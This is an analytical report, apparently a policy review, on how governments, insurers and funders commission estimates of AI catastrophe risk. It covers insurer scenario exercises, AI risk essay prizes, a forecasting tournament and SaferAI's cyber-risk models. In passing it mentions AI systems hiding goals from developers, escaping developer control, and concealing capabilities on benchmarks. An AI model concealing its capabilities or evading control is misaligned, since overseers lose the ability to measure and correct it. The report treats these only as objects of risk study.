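Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers jointly fund a research body to study risks that could hit many policyholders at once. They base the idea on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers have funded since 1959 and whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. A permanent institute could update its risk models every year, which a prize winner has no obligation to do. It would also have to decide how much to publish, since an insurer that can use the results without paying has little reason to join.

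Speed matters more for AI than for floods. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about elevenfold in the fourteen months between Pakistan's application and its call for proposals, but only by about a third in the seven weeks that insurers had to answer the 2026 data call. Writing a new scenario each year would also give the government a regular chance to drop outdated assumptions.

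### Harms that are global and cascading

Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI catastrophes might be much larger than the attacks in the terrorism exercise, might cross borders, and might set off further catastrophes. Their main reply is that the damage would often resemble something insurers already estimate. For example, a power station that burns down costs the same whether or not the attackers used AI.

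This reply works well for physical damage, but AI could also cause losses with no close equivalent in a terrorism scenario. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) warns that the failure of a single AI model could cause thousands of losses among otherwise unrelated policyholders. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models that AI agents run on.

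If an insurer has 1,000 policyholders that use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs the insurer $1 million, the average loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect to receive more than 25 claims in a year less than once in 10,000 years. If the policyholders are instead divided equally among three AI providers, each with a 1% chance per year of a failure that affects all its customers, the average loss is the same, but the insurer loses at least $333 million about once in 34 years.

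To estimate that loss, an insurer has to know which provider each policyholder uses. In the Virginia scenario, by contrast, it can look up the addresses of the buildings it covers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says insurers can't see which AI models their customers run or what they use them for. This step, which insurers do best for terrorism, would therefore be the hardest for AI. A compulsory data call might help over time by giving insurers a reason to ask their customers for this information.

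Many insurers are also trying to stop covering AI. CSIS cites a press report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. If a catastrophe did $50 billion of damage that insurers would once have covered, and exclusions now applied to half of it, a data call on insured losses would return only $25 billion. A government that wanted to measure the harm would have to ask insurers for losses before exclusions.

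Cascades are even harder to estimate. The Treasury specifies the extent of an attack and adds up what insurers expect to pay on their own policies. It assumes that cloud services return within a week, which makes the insurers' answers comparable, but in an AI scenario the length of the disruption could be the largest uncertainty. The Treasury could ask for losses after a day, a week and a month to show how fast they grow, but the totals would still miss much of the economic damage. Trout and colleagues think that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, cost several trillion dollars in lost output, partly because insurers would suddenly withdraw cover. Insurers can't estimate that lost output from their own policies, so the government would also need an economic model.

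Losses that cross borders seem a more manageable problem. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) cites NotPetya, a cyberattack that began in Ukraine in 2017 and spread across Europe, Asia and the Americas. A purely American exercise would have captured only part of the damage. If American and British regulators gave insurers the same AI scenario, as the list of bodies in Trout and colleagues' report would allow, the regulators could add their results together, as long as they counted each loss only once.

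FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, objects that the terrorism programme was not designed for cyber risk and proposes a separate federal reinsurance scheme. That objection concerns who should pay for losses, and a government could copy the scenario exercise without promising to pay for any. The recovery of terrorism insurance since 2001, which Carpenter and colleagues cite in support of the exercise, is weak evidence for it because Congress's promise to share insurers' losses had already been in place for fourteen years before the first data call.

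The terrorism programme also covers only acts that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. The Treasury could easily write next year's scenario about terrorists who use AI. It would probably need new authority from Congress to write one about an accident at an AI provider or an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

### When insurers share the same error

Carpenter and colleagues argue that results from nearly all insurers in the market are more reliable than results from a few. As with the averaged flu forecasts, this holds only if the insurers make different mistakes. But Moody's is already developing a commercial tool that assigns losses to the Treasury's categories. If most insurers bought it, an error in the tool would appear in most of the results.

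Suppose that *n* insurers of equal size each make a typical error of 50%, and that the correlation between any two insurers' errors is *r*. The typical error in their combined total is

50% × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*).

| Number of insurers | Error if mistakes are independent (*r* = 0) | Error if mistakes are correlated (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 39% |
| 57 | 6.6% | 35.7% |
| 700 | 1.9% | 35.4% |

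Increasing the number of firms in the Lloyd's exercise from 57 to 700 would cut the error by more than two-thirds if the firms' mistakes were independent, but would make almost no difference if they were correlated.

Using a wider variety of tools would reduce the error far more than adding insurers. If the correlation comes entirely from a shared tool, dividing the 700 insurers equally among four independently built tools would cut the error from 35% to about 18%. The Treasury could start by asking each insurer which tool it used and comparing the results.

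A government could also split the work by compelling insurers to report their exposure, which only they can supply, and paying several outside teams to model the hazard and the vulnerability. The teams would all use the same pooled exposure data, so any disagreement between them would come from their assumptions. The alliance's open data formats are partly meant to allow this kind of comparison. The Treasury already has some of the necessary data. Its 2026 report models three cyber events, including a ransomware attack on a computer operating system, on portfolios built from the data call.

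## Essay prizes on AI risk

In 2022 and 2023, two philanthropic funders announced essay contests on how likely advanced AI is to arrive and to cause a catastrophe. They planned to judge entries largely by whether they changed the funders' own minds. The US Treasury, by contrast, asks insurers what an attack would cost but not how likely it is.

### The Future Fund's contest

The Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened its essay contest on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in September 2022. It defined AGI roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, published his own probability estimates and offered money to anyone who persuaded him to change them.

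| Proposition | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

Beckstead called these figures fair betting odds and did not claim that they came from a detailed model. He wanted outsiders to challenge them because the fund might otherwise misdirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

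The thresholds gave entrants a reason to exaggerate. An entrant who thought the probability of catastrophe was 12% was not guaranteed a reward for persuading the fund of that figure. A 4% chance of persuading the fund that the probability was below 3% was worth $60,000 on average, more than the $50,000 set aside for each of the three most informative analyses. Beckstead thought this problem was hard to avoid because the fund wanted information that would change its decisions. He also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, and entrants who agreed with him could win it.

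Entrants might reasonably doubt that a funder that had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. As a check, the fund planned to have superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions) review some entries and recommend further prizes.

FTX went bankrupt before the December deadline. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead warned that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Entrants therefore bore the risk that the sponsor would fail, as well as the usual risk of losing.

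### Open Philanthropy's replacement

Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, launched a smaller contest in March 2023. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's and hoped that people would submit work they had begun for the earlier one. Entrants had to address one of two questions:

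1. What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
2. If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

Open Philanthropy offered two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, or $225,000 in all. Under its *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, judges scored each entry from 0 to 10 on how much it changed their beliefs (weighted 67%) and on how much it clarified the underlying concepts (33%).

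Suppose an entrant submitted a careful risk model that confirmed exactly what a judge already believed. Its highest possible score would be

0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 10 = 3.3.

An essay that earned 6 for changing beliefs and 4 for clarity would score 5.3 and beat it. Open Philanthropy (2023) counted changes in the shape of a judge's probability distribution as well as its centre, so a model could still do well by surprising the judges or by making them more or less certain. But unlike a proper scoring rule, the judging didn't take actual outcomes into account, so a persuasive but mistaken essay could win.

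The result also depended on who was judging. The judges' estimates for the second question ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that convinced all of them that the answer was 20% would raise the lowest estimate by about 15 percentage points, lower the highest by about 30, and leave a judge who already believed 20% unmoved. Open Philanthropy kept the panel anonymous so that entrants could not tailor their essays to a particular judge's beliefs. It chose the judges from its own employees and contractors because it wanted to know what would change its thinking.

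### The winning entries

The contest attracted 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners.

| Prize | Author | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will make a sudden leap beyond human control |
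| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is less than 1% likely, by default, to hide its real goals from its developers |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Broadly comparable events can supply a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential threat |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Uncertainty about each step to catastrophe makes a low risk more likely than people think |

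Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every argument and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

Most of these entries are not risk models, and only Bates's comes close to one that someone else could use. Halperin and his co-authors reasoned from interest rates, which should be high if savers expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon. Interest rates are evidence of what investors believe, but they don't describe how AI would cause harm. Wheaton's figure covers one step towards a catastrophe, and Freitas-Groff's approach starts from other events rather than a chain of causes.

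### Bates's spreadsheet

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* starts from a calculation by Joe Carlsmith, whose research Open Philanthropy lists among the work that broadly represents its judges' views. Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. Bates adapted the steps to the Future Fund's question and surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

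| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Average answer | Average among experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AGI with the intended goals is much harder to build than attractive AGI without them | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
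| The damage grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates then looked at the spread of answers behind each average. A forecast that multiplies six probabilities will be low if any one of them is low. When he combined the answers into many synthetic forecasts, the risk was below 3% in more than half of them. His headline figure was 1.6%.

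That figure is a geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low values. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The geometric mean is 2%, but someone betting on a catastrophe would need the ordinary average, about 20%. According to a reader's summary in the discussion of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's results imply a 7.6% chance that the risk exceeds 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least

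0.076 × 35% = 2.7%

to the ordinary average, so 1.6% is too low as a betting probability on his own numbers. His analysis is more useful to a funder who is deciding whether to pay for research into which kind of world we live in, and he recommended such research.

The result also depends on the assumption that a catastrophe requires every step. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion in which participants argued that this assumption biases Carlsmith's structure towards optimism. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the overall risk would be about 14%.

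Other analysts can run Bates's spreadsheet and change its inputs. Bates published the survey questions and a list of their faults, such as some respondents disagreeing about what a question meant. He also replaced answers of 100% with 99%, so someone who had answered 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who had answered 100%. The model is harder to keep up to date, because Bates expected another project to produce better numbers and the prize did not require him to maintain his own. An insurer could not use the model, because it covers only one outcome and gives no probabilities for smaller losses.

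Bates's search for earlier work helps explain why the contest produced so few models. He found eleven models that specified the steps to catastrophe and gave a probability for each step. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews that used much the same structure with different probabilities.

### How far the judges changed their minds

Most of the winners argued for less concern about AI than the judges felt, and some readers took this as a sign that Open Philanthropy now saw less danger. Schukraft replied in the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He wrote that the foundation had been looking for the best challenges to its views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical.

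His explanation accounts for the direction of the winning essays, but it is hard to reconcile with a criterion that gave two-thirds of the marks for changing beliefs. The judges may have ranked the entries by small changes in belief, or given credit for arguments they thought ought to trouble someone else, but outsiders can't tell which without the scores.

Another reader complained that nobody knew which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected, and expected most of the effort to be wasted. This reader had published a rebuttal of the interest rate essay and could not see why the essay had ranked so highly. Schukraft replied but did not identify an argument that had changed a judge's mind or a grant that the foundation would now make differently. The contest therefore provides little evidence that any entry affected a decision. The judges could have provided more by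 recording their probabilities before and after reading each finalist and publishing the changes anonymously.

### The existential risk tournament

Open Philanthropy considered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and gave a separate award of $75,000 to the organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute had run the tournament from June to October 2022 without funding from the foundation. In December 2022 the foundation had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research, 28 times the prize fund of the essay contest.

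The tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described mixed teams that would forecast events less than three years, ten years and more than thirty years ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants went through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved others' forecasts.

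Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored soon enough to pay forecasters for accuracy, so the institute tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The prediction criterion rewards knowledge of the group's opinion, which may be wrong.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks*” gives these median estimates for all causes combined:

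| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups differed most over AI. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 0.38%, about a fortieth of Beckstead's 15%. But his figure assumed that AGI would arrive, and it covered other permanent disasters as well as extinction.

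The organisers had hoped that the groups would converge as they shared what they knew, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

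The format may have contributed. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants wrote that teammates often took more than a week to reply and that a single forecast could take 90 minutes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in such risks.

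In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Experts may be less easily swayed, but a commissioner who pays for expert probabilities should test more than one wording.

Unlike the essays, the tournament produced forecasts that could be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

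| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts gave the four results a higher joint probability than the superforecasters did. It would be about 65 times as high if the results were independent, but faster progress in AI would raise all four, so the experts' true advantage is much smaller. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

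The institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so a funder could not use these results to choose between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

### The actuaries' call for essays

The Society of Actuaries, a North American professional body, tried a cheaper approach in 2024. Its *Risks Emerging from Artificial Intelligence (AI) Widespread Use* offered up to $10,000 in awards for essays of 500 to 2,500 words on potentially catastrophic risks. The call mentioned estimating the likelihood and impact of events, but the judges were to consider creativity, originality and potential to promote further thought. Winners had to assign their copyright to the society.

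In August 2024, the Society of Actuaries published six essays in *Risks Emerging from Artificial Intelligence Widespread Use*. Hanchen Wang and Yongqi Liang won first prize for a survey of dangers ranging from loss of privacy to loss of human control. Sam Gutterman won second prize for arguing that actuaries should not rely too heavily on historical data or on AI trained on it. Neither essay estimates the probability or cost of an AI catastrophe. Three of the other four concern bias and discrimination, which are serious harms but not obviously the catastrophes the society had asked about.

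The Casualty Actuarial Society's 1992 competition, which had the same prize fund, produced Mack's method. Mack had a head start from his earlier research, but the judges also asked for an example that readers could replicate. The 2024 criteria would not have given an actuary with a working calculation any advantage over a good essayist.

The Society of Actuaries has kept the format. It used much the same criteria for *Impact of AI on Mortality* (2024), which also contains six essays, and published another collection, *2025 AI*, in November 2025.

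### Why the calls drew arguments, and what they are good for

Open Philanthropy's rules favored written arguments. Entries needed at least 500 words of prose, and a spreadsheet was optional. Judges expected to find essays of more than 5,000 words harder to engage with, and the rules warned that longer essays might score lower. Entrants had twelve weeks and received no advance funding to collect data or write software. Titles listed under AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* suggest that the earlier contest also attracted arguments. They include "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" and an essay by Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman on why AI won't take over the world.

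An essay prize is a reasonable purchase for a funder that wants objections to its views. Open Philanthropy paid $225,000 in prizes, or about $1,670 per submission. A foundation about to spend $200 million on AI risk would recover that amount if the essays made its spending just over 0.1% more effective. However, if each of the 129 unsuccessful submissions took 40 hours, valued at $50 an hour, they required $258,000 of unpaid work, more than the whole prize fund.

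Essay prizes are also open to people a funder would be unlikely to hire. Bates came from health economics and admitted that his knowledge of AI risk was years out of date, but he applied a standard method from his own field to a calculation that specialists had been discussing without using it. The actuaries' first prize went to two people, an undergraduate and a graduate who hoped to become an actuary.

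An essay can also supply an assumption that a modeller would have missed. The model in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* lets users combine an internal estimate with outside evidence, and participants in the discussion cited market interest rates as one reason to lower the result. They suggested weighting the two sources equally. For example, an internal estimate of 20% and an outside estimate of 2% would give a simple average of 11%. Halperin and his co-authors gave modellers a reason to include the outside estimate, but a commissioner would have to pay someone separately to produce it and build the calculation.

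## Grants for quantitative AI risk models

The essay prizes produced arguments, with one spreadsheet among the winners. In December 2025 the research group SaferAI and its collaborators published nine risk models that estimate how much AI increases the yearly losses from different kinds of cyberattack. These models are closer to what an insurer or regulator could use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it.

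Neither paper names a funder for SaferAI. The acknowledgements list only one grant, from the European Union, which partly supported co-author Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. They don't mention that SaferAI also has a part in an EU tender for AI risk modelling. Readers therefore can't tell who paid for the nine risk models, how much they cost or whether the money came with conditions. This matters to a commissioner because the European Code counts evaluators as independent only if they don't depend financially on the company they assess. Two co-authors work for Cisco, which sells security products and could gain if customers expected more attacks.

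### Choosing scenarios and setting a baseline

The method has six steps, beginning with the choice of scenarios. Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its attacker, target and method of attack. Their lists of these allowed 560 combinations. They removed unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favoured attacks that had been common and that AI seemed likely to help. The nine that remained range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state.

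Two of the nine scenarios concern ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. One covers attacks on large firms and the other covers attacks on small ones. In the small-firm scenario, the attackers are groups of about ten people with about $1 million in resources. They target firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and hope for an average ransom of about $100,000. This is the only scenario for which human experts estimated the effect of AI, so it is the best test of the method.

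The second step is to break the scenario into four parameters: the number of groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm from each success. Attackers must complete several stages to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage. In the invented example of criminals attacking firms, the 2% success rate might come from three stages with chances of 50%, 20% and 20%, each estimated assuming the previous stage has succeeded. If AI raised one of the 20% chances to 30%, the overall rate would rise to 3%.

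The table divides the rest of that example in the same way.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 | 28% |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 12 | 22% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| Loss per success | $5 million | $5 million | 0% |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $45 million | 100% |

The expected loss grows by a factor of 2.25 and the chance of success by a factor of 1.5. Since 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, the chance of success accounts for half the growth. In general, a parameter's share is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. Murray and colleagues made this calculation for all nine scenarios and found that no parameter was consistently the most important. The number of attacks per group was never the largest contributor.

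A modeller has to decide how finely to divide an attack. Short, specific steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. However, a list of steps leaves out routes that nobody wrote down, which an expert who judges the whole attack at once may allow for. More steps also mean more estimates to pay for.

In the third step, the team used past incidents and figures from police, government agencies and security companies to estimate each parameter for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI. Much of the evidence was poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so sources gave widely different values for the same quantity.

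An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he read the figures carefully. But the test covered only one reviewer and three errors, and it can't show whether the other nine probabilities were right. Murray and colleagues also worry that experts who see a finished number may stay too close to it.

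### From benchmark scores to expert estimates

The fourth step is to choose measurements that can stand in for how useful AI is to criminals. The team considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system to mark the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and the team ranked these tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

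The fifth step links the benchmarks to the parameters. For each parameter, the team picked one benchmark and about five of its tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, they asked experts to estimate the parameter if criminals had full access to an AI system that could reliably solve that task and any easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. A user can then look up a new AI system's benchmark scores and read off the corresponding parameters without asking the experts again.

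SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the small-firm ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. With ten parameters and five levels of AI, each expert had 50 estimates to make. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts worked alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then estimated everything again. Over both rounds, nine people would have supplied

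9 × 50 × 4 × 2 = 3,600 numbers,

as well as written reasons, for one scenario out of nine.

The process took too much of the experts' time to repeat for the other eight scenarios. SaferAI instead had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce the estimates while playing five specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### Combining the estimates by simulation

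The last step turns the estimates into a distribution for the yearly loss. For parameters without a natural upper limit, such as the number of groups or the harm from an attack, the team used a curve whose average is

(lower limit + 4 × best guess + upper limit) / 6.

They derived the limits from the expert's range and stated confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess for the harm is $4 million and the limits are $1 million and $13 million. The average is (1 + 4 × 4 + 13) / 6 = $5 million, which is higher than the best guess because the expert thinks a large surprise is more likely to be bad than good.

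A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times. Taking all the values from one expert preserves any link between an expert's opinions on different parameters. If the experts who expect more attacks also expect a higher success rate, mixing values from different experts would make the average loss too low.

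The simulation doesn't represent links between factors within a single expert's view. For example, more criminals would probably join in if attacks became more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues did not model this. Jackson and colleagues made the same criticism of AI risk models in general.

### What the small-firm ransomware model found

The team calculated the loss at two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and the best system on BountyBench had solved 12.5%. The second was a future system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Human experts expected the loss to keep rising as AI solved harder tasks, and they were less certain about the more capable systems.

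They also disagreed a great deal. The simulated losses were so skewed that their average was higher than at least three-quarters of the results. A few very large estimates can produce this pattern. If three results are $10 million and the fourth is $170 million, the average is $50 million.

Some experts seem not to have recognised how uncertain they were. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of an expert's range and its distance from the group's average. It averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so at least one was hardly less confident when far from the group. Another gave a value a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and one gave the same answer for all five levels of AI.

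The simulated experts agreed closely with the human ones about probabilities, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attacks, they were sometimes as much as 70% lower. Such gaps multiply. If the number of groups, the attacks per group and the harm per attack were all 70% lower, the loss would be

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

of the human estimate. The actual gap was smaller than this, but the increase in risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times the increase from the simulated ones. In the invented example, that is the difference between blaming AI for $25 million of losses a year and blaming it for over $250 million.

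The human experts could be wrong, and the true values might be closer to the simulated estimates or outside both sets. But SaferAI had no human panel for the other eight scenarios, so if the simulated estimates were too low in this scenario, they may have been too low in those as well. The simulated estimates were also inconsistent, with a smaller effect sometimes given for a more capable AI system even though, under the instructions, it could do everything the weaker one could.

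### What the estimates can support

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, it appeared to reduce the loss. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also attribute the reduction to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

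This can happen because the formula for the average uses the limits as well as the best guess. The expert whose best guess was $4 million gave limits of $1 million and $13 million. A simulated expert might keep the same best guess but give limits of $3 million and $5 million. The average would fall from $5 million to $4 million, although nobody had argued that attacks would do less harm. If the averages for the number of groups and the attacks per group also fell by a fifth, the expected loss would fall by about half.

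Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions until others have validated them. They think the results can already help with comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. Even that may be optimistic, because the way the formula responds to narrow ranges helped turn an increase into a decrease. A commissioner could more safely use the risk models to identify which parameters experts disagree about, and then fund better evidence on them.

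The results also do not show how likely a loss of more than $1 billion is, which is the question California's law raises. Suppose every expert believes there is a 1% chance each year of a single $1 billion loss and no chance of any other loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Because the experts agree, the simulation would return $10 million every time, with no sign that a much larger loss was possible. The spread in SaferAI's results shows only how unsure experts are about the average annual loss, not how much larger the loss could be in a bad year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

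### Weak proxies and missing scenarios

Murray and colleagues discuss most of the objections to their work. The panel was a convenience sample, made up of whoever was available, and few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity to replace or enlarge it. Separate projects also draw on the same people. For example, John Halstead and Luca Righetti have published their own estimates of how AI could contribute to catastrophes, and both advised on or reviewed SaferAI's method.

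Benchmarks are another weak point. The team had to use the same two benchmarks even for steps that depend on deception, although solving a competition puzzle is poor evidence that an AI system can deceive an employee. Adam Swanda, one of the Cisco co-authors, had already written *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* with Kamilė Lukošiūtė. The scores may also be too low, either because testers did not try hard enough or because an AI system concealed what it could do. Scores that are too low would lower the estimates in all nine risk models.

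The team assumed that every attacker had unrestricted access to AI, and they did not model how defenders would respond. Both choices tend to raise the estimates. If safeguards denied useful AI to 60% of the criminals in the invented example, the expected loss would be

0.6 × $20 million + 0.4 × $45 million = $30 million,

instead of $45 million. The team left safeguards out because determined attackers could still get around them. A regulator deciding whether to require better safeguards would need that factor put back.

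New kinds of attack are harder to add because the method multiplies how often an attack happens without AI, which for a new attack is zero. The preference for attacks with a history also favours crimes that AI makes more common over crimes that AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues defend this because they expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That defence is less convincing for an insurer or regulator planning several years ahead.

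Rodriguez and colleagues had better data and took a different approach. They used Google's records of more than 12,000 incidents to find the most expensive parts of an attack, then asked how much AI would reduce the cost of those parts. Murray and colleagues say that private records like these could improve their own baselines.

### Can someone else use the risk models?

An outside analyst could do more with SaferAI's work than with most of the prize essays. For the small-firm ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues published the full baseline and the values with AI, so a reader could recalculate the loss with different assumptions. They did not publish full baselines for the other eight scenarios. They promised a separate release of the code, the instructions for the simulated experts, the human experts' reasons and an interactive tool, and whether others can run all nine scenarios depends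 on that release.

A quantitative model is easier to check than a purely verbal assessment because a critic can dispute one number at a time. The papers describe how the team chose each benchmark and report odd answers that the team could have left out. But a critic can't compare the final loss estimate with what happened. AI systems and criminal behaviour are both changing, so it is difficult to say which caused a rise in attacks, and the problem is worse for rare disasters.

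Benchmarks make part of the updating easy. When a developer releases a new AI system, an analyst can enter its scores and recalculate the loss. Once AI can solve every task in the benchmarks, the team would have to find harder ones and question the experts again. The baselines also go out of date, since ransom payments can change sharply from year to year. Neither paper says who will pay for this maintenance.

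Neither paper reports that anyone has used the estimates in a decision. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set limits on risk itself, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by requiring failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours. The nine scenarios can't yet support a comparable limit for AI, because they don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. SaferAI had to define each scenario narrowly so that experts could estimate its risk.

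### The grants that could pay for more

Hiring human experts for all nine scenarios might not be very expensive. Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert. If that means 60 hours at $150 an hour, a panel of nine costs $81,000 and nine panels cost $729,000, not counting the modellers' salaries. A typical actuarial research award of $40,000 to $50,000 would not pay for one panel. Recruiting the experts might be harder than funding them, because filling nine separate panels at SaferAI's acceptance rate would require inviting 387 people.

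A British government programme could have paid for part of this. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) announced about 20 exploratory grants, with a chance to bid later for larger projects. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, ran the programme with UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. Researchers from any field could apply if they were based in Britain and their organisation could receive the money. SaferAI could have joined a bid through a British partner, such as the University of Edinburgh, where one of the cyber paper's co-authors works.

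The UK AI Safety Institute wanted to look beyond AI systems to the infrastructure and institutions around them, and gave priority to concrete ways of dealing with serious risks. A risk model could have qualified for a grant, but so could a new safeguard or a study of how hospitals use AI. The grant announcement included no funding amounts and came out before applications opened, so it can't show how many grants went to risk models rather than tests, benchmarks or policy papers.

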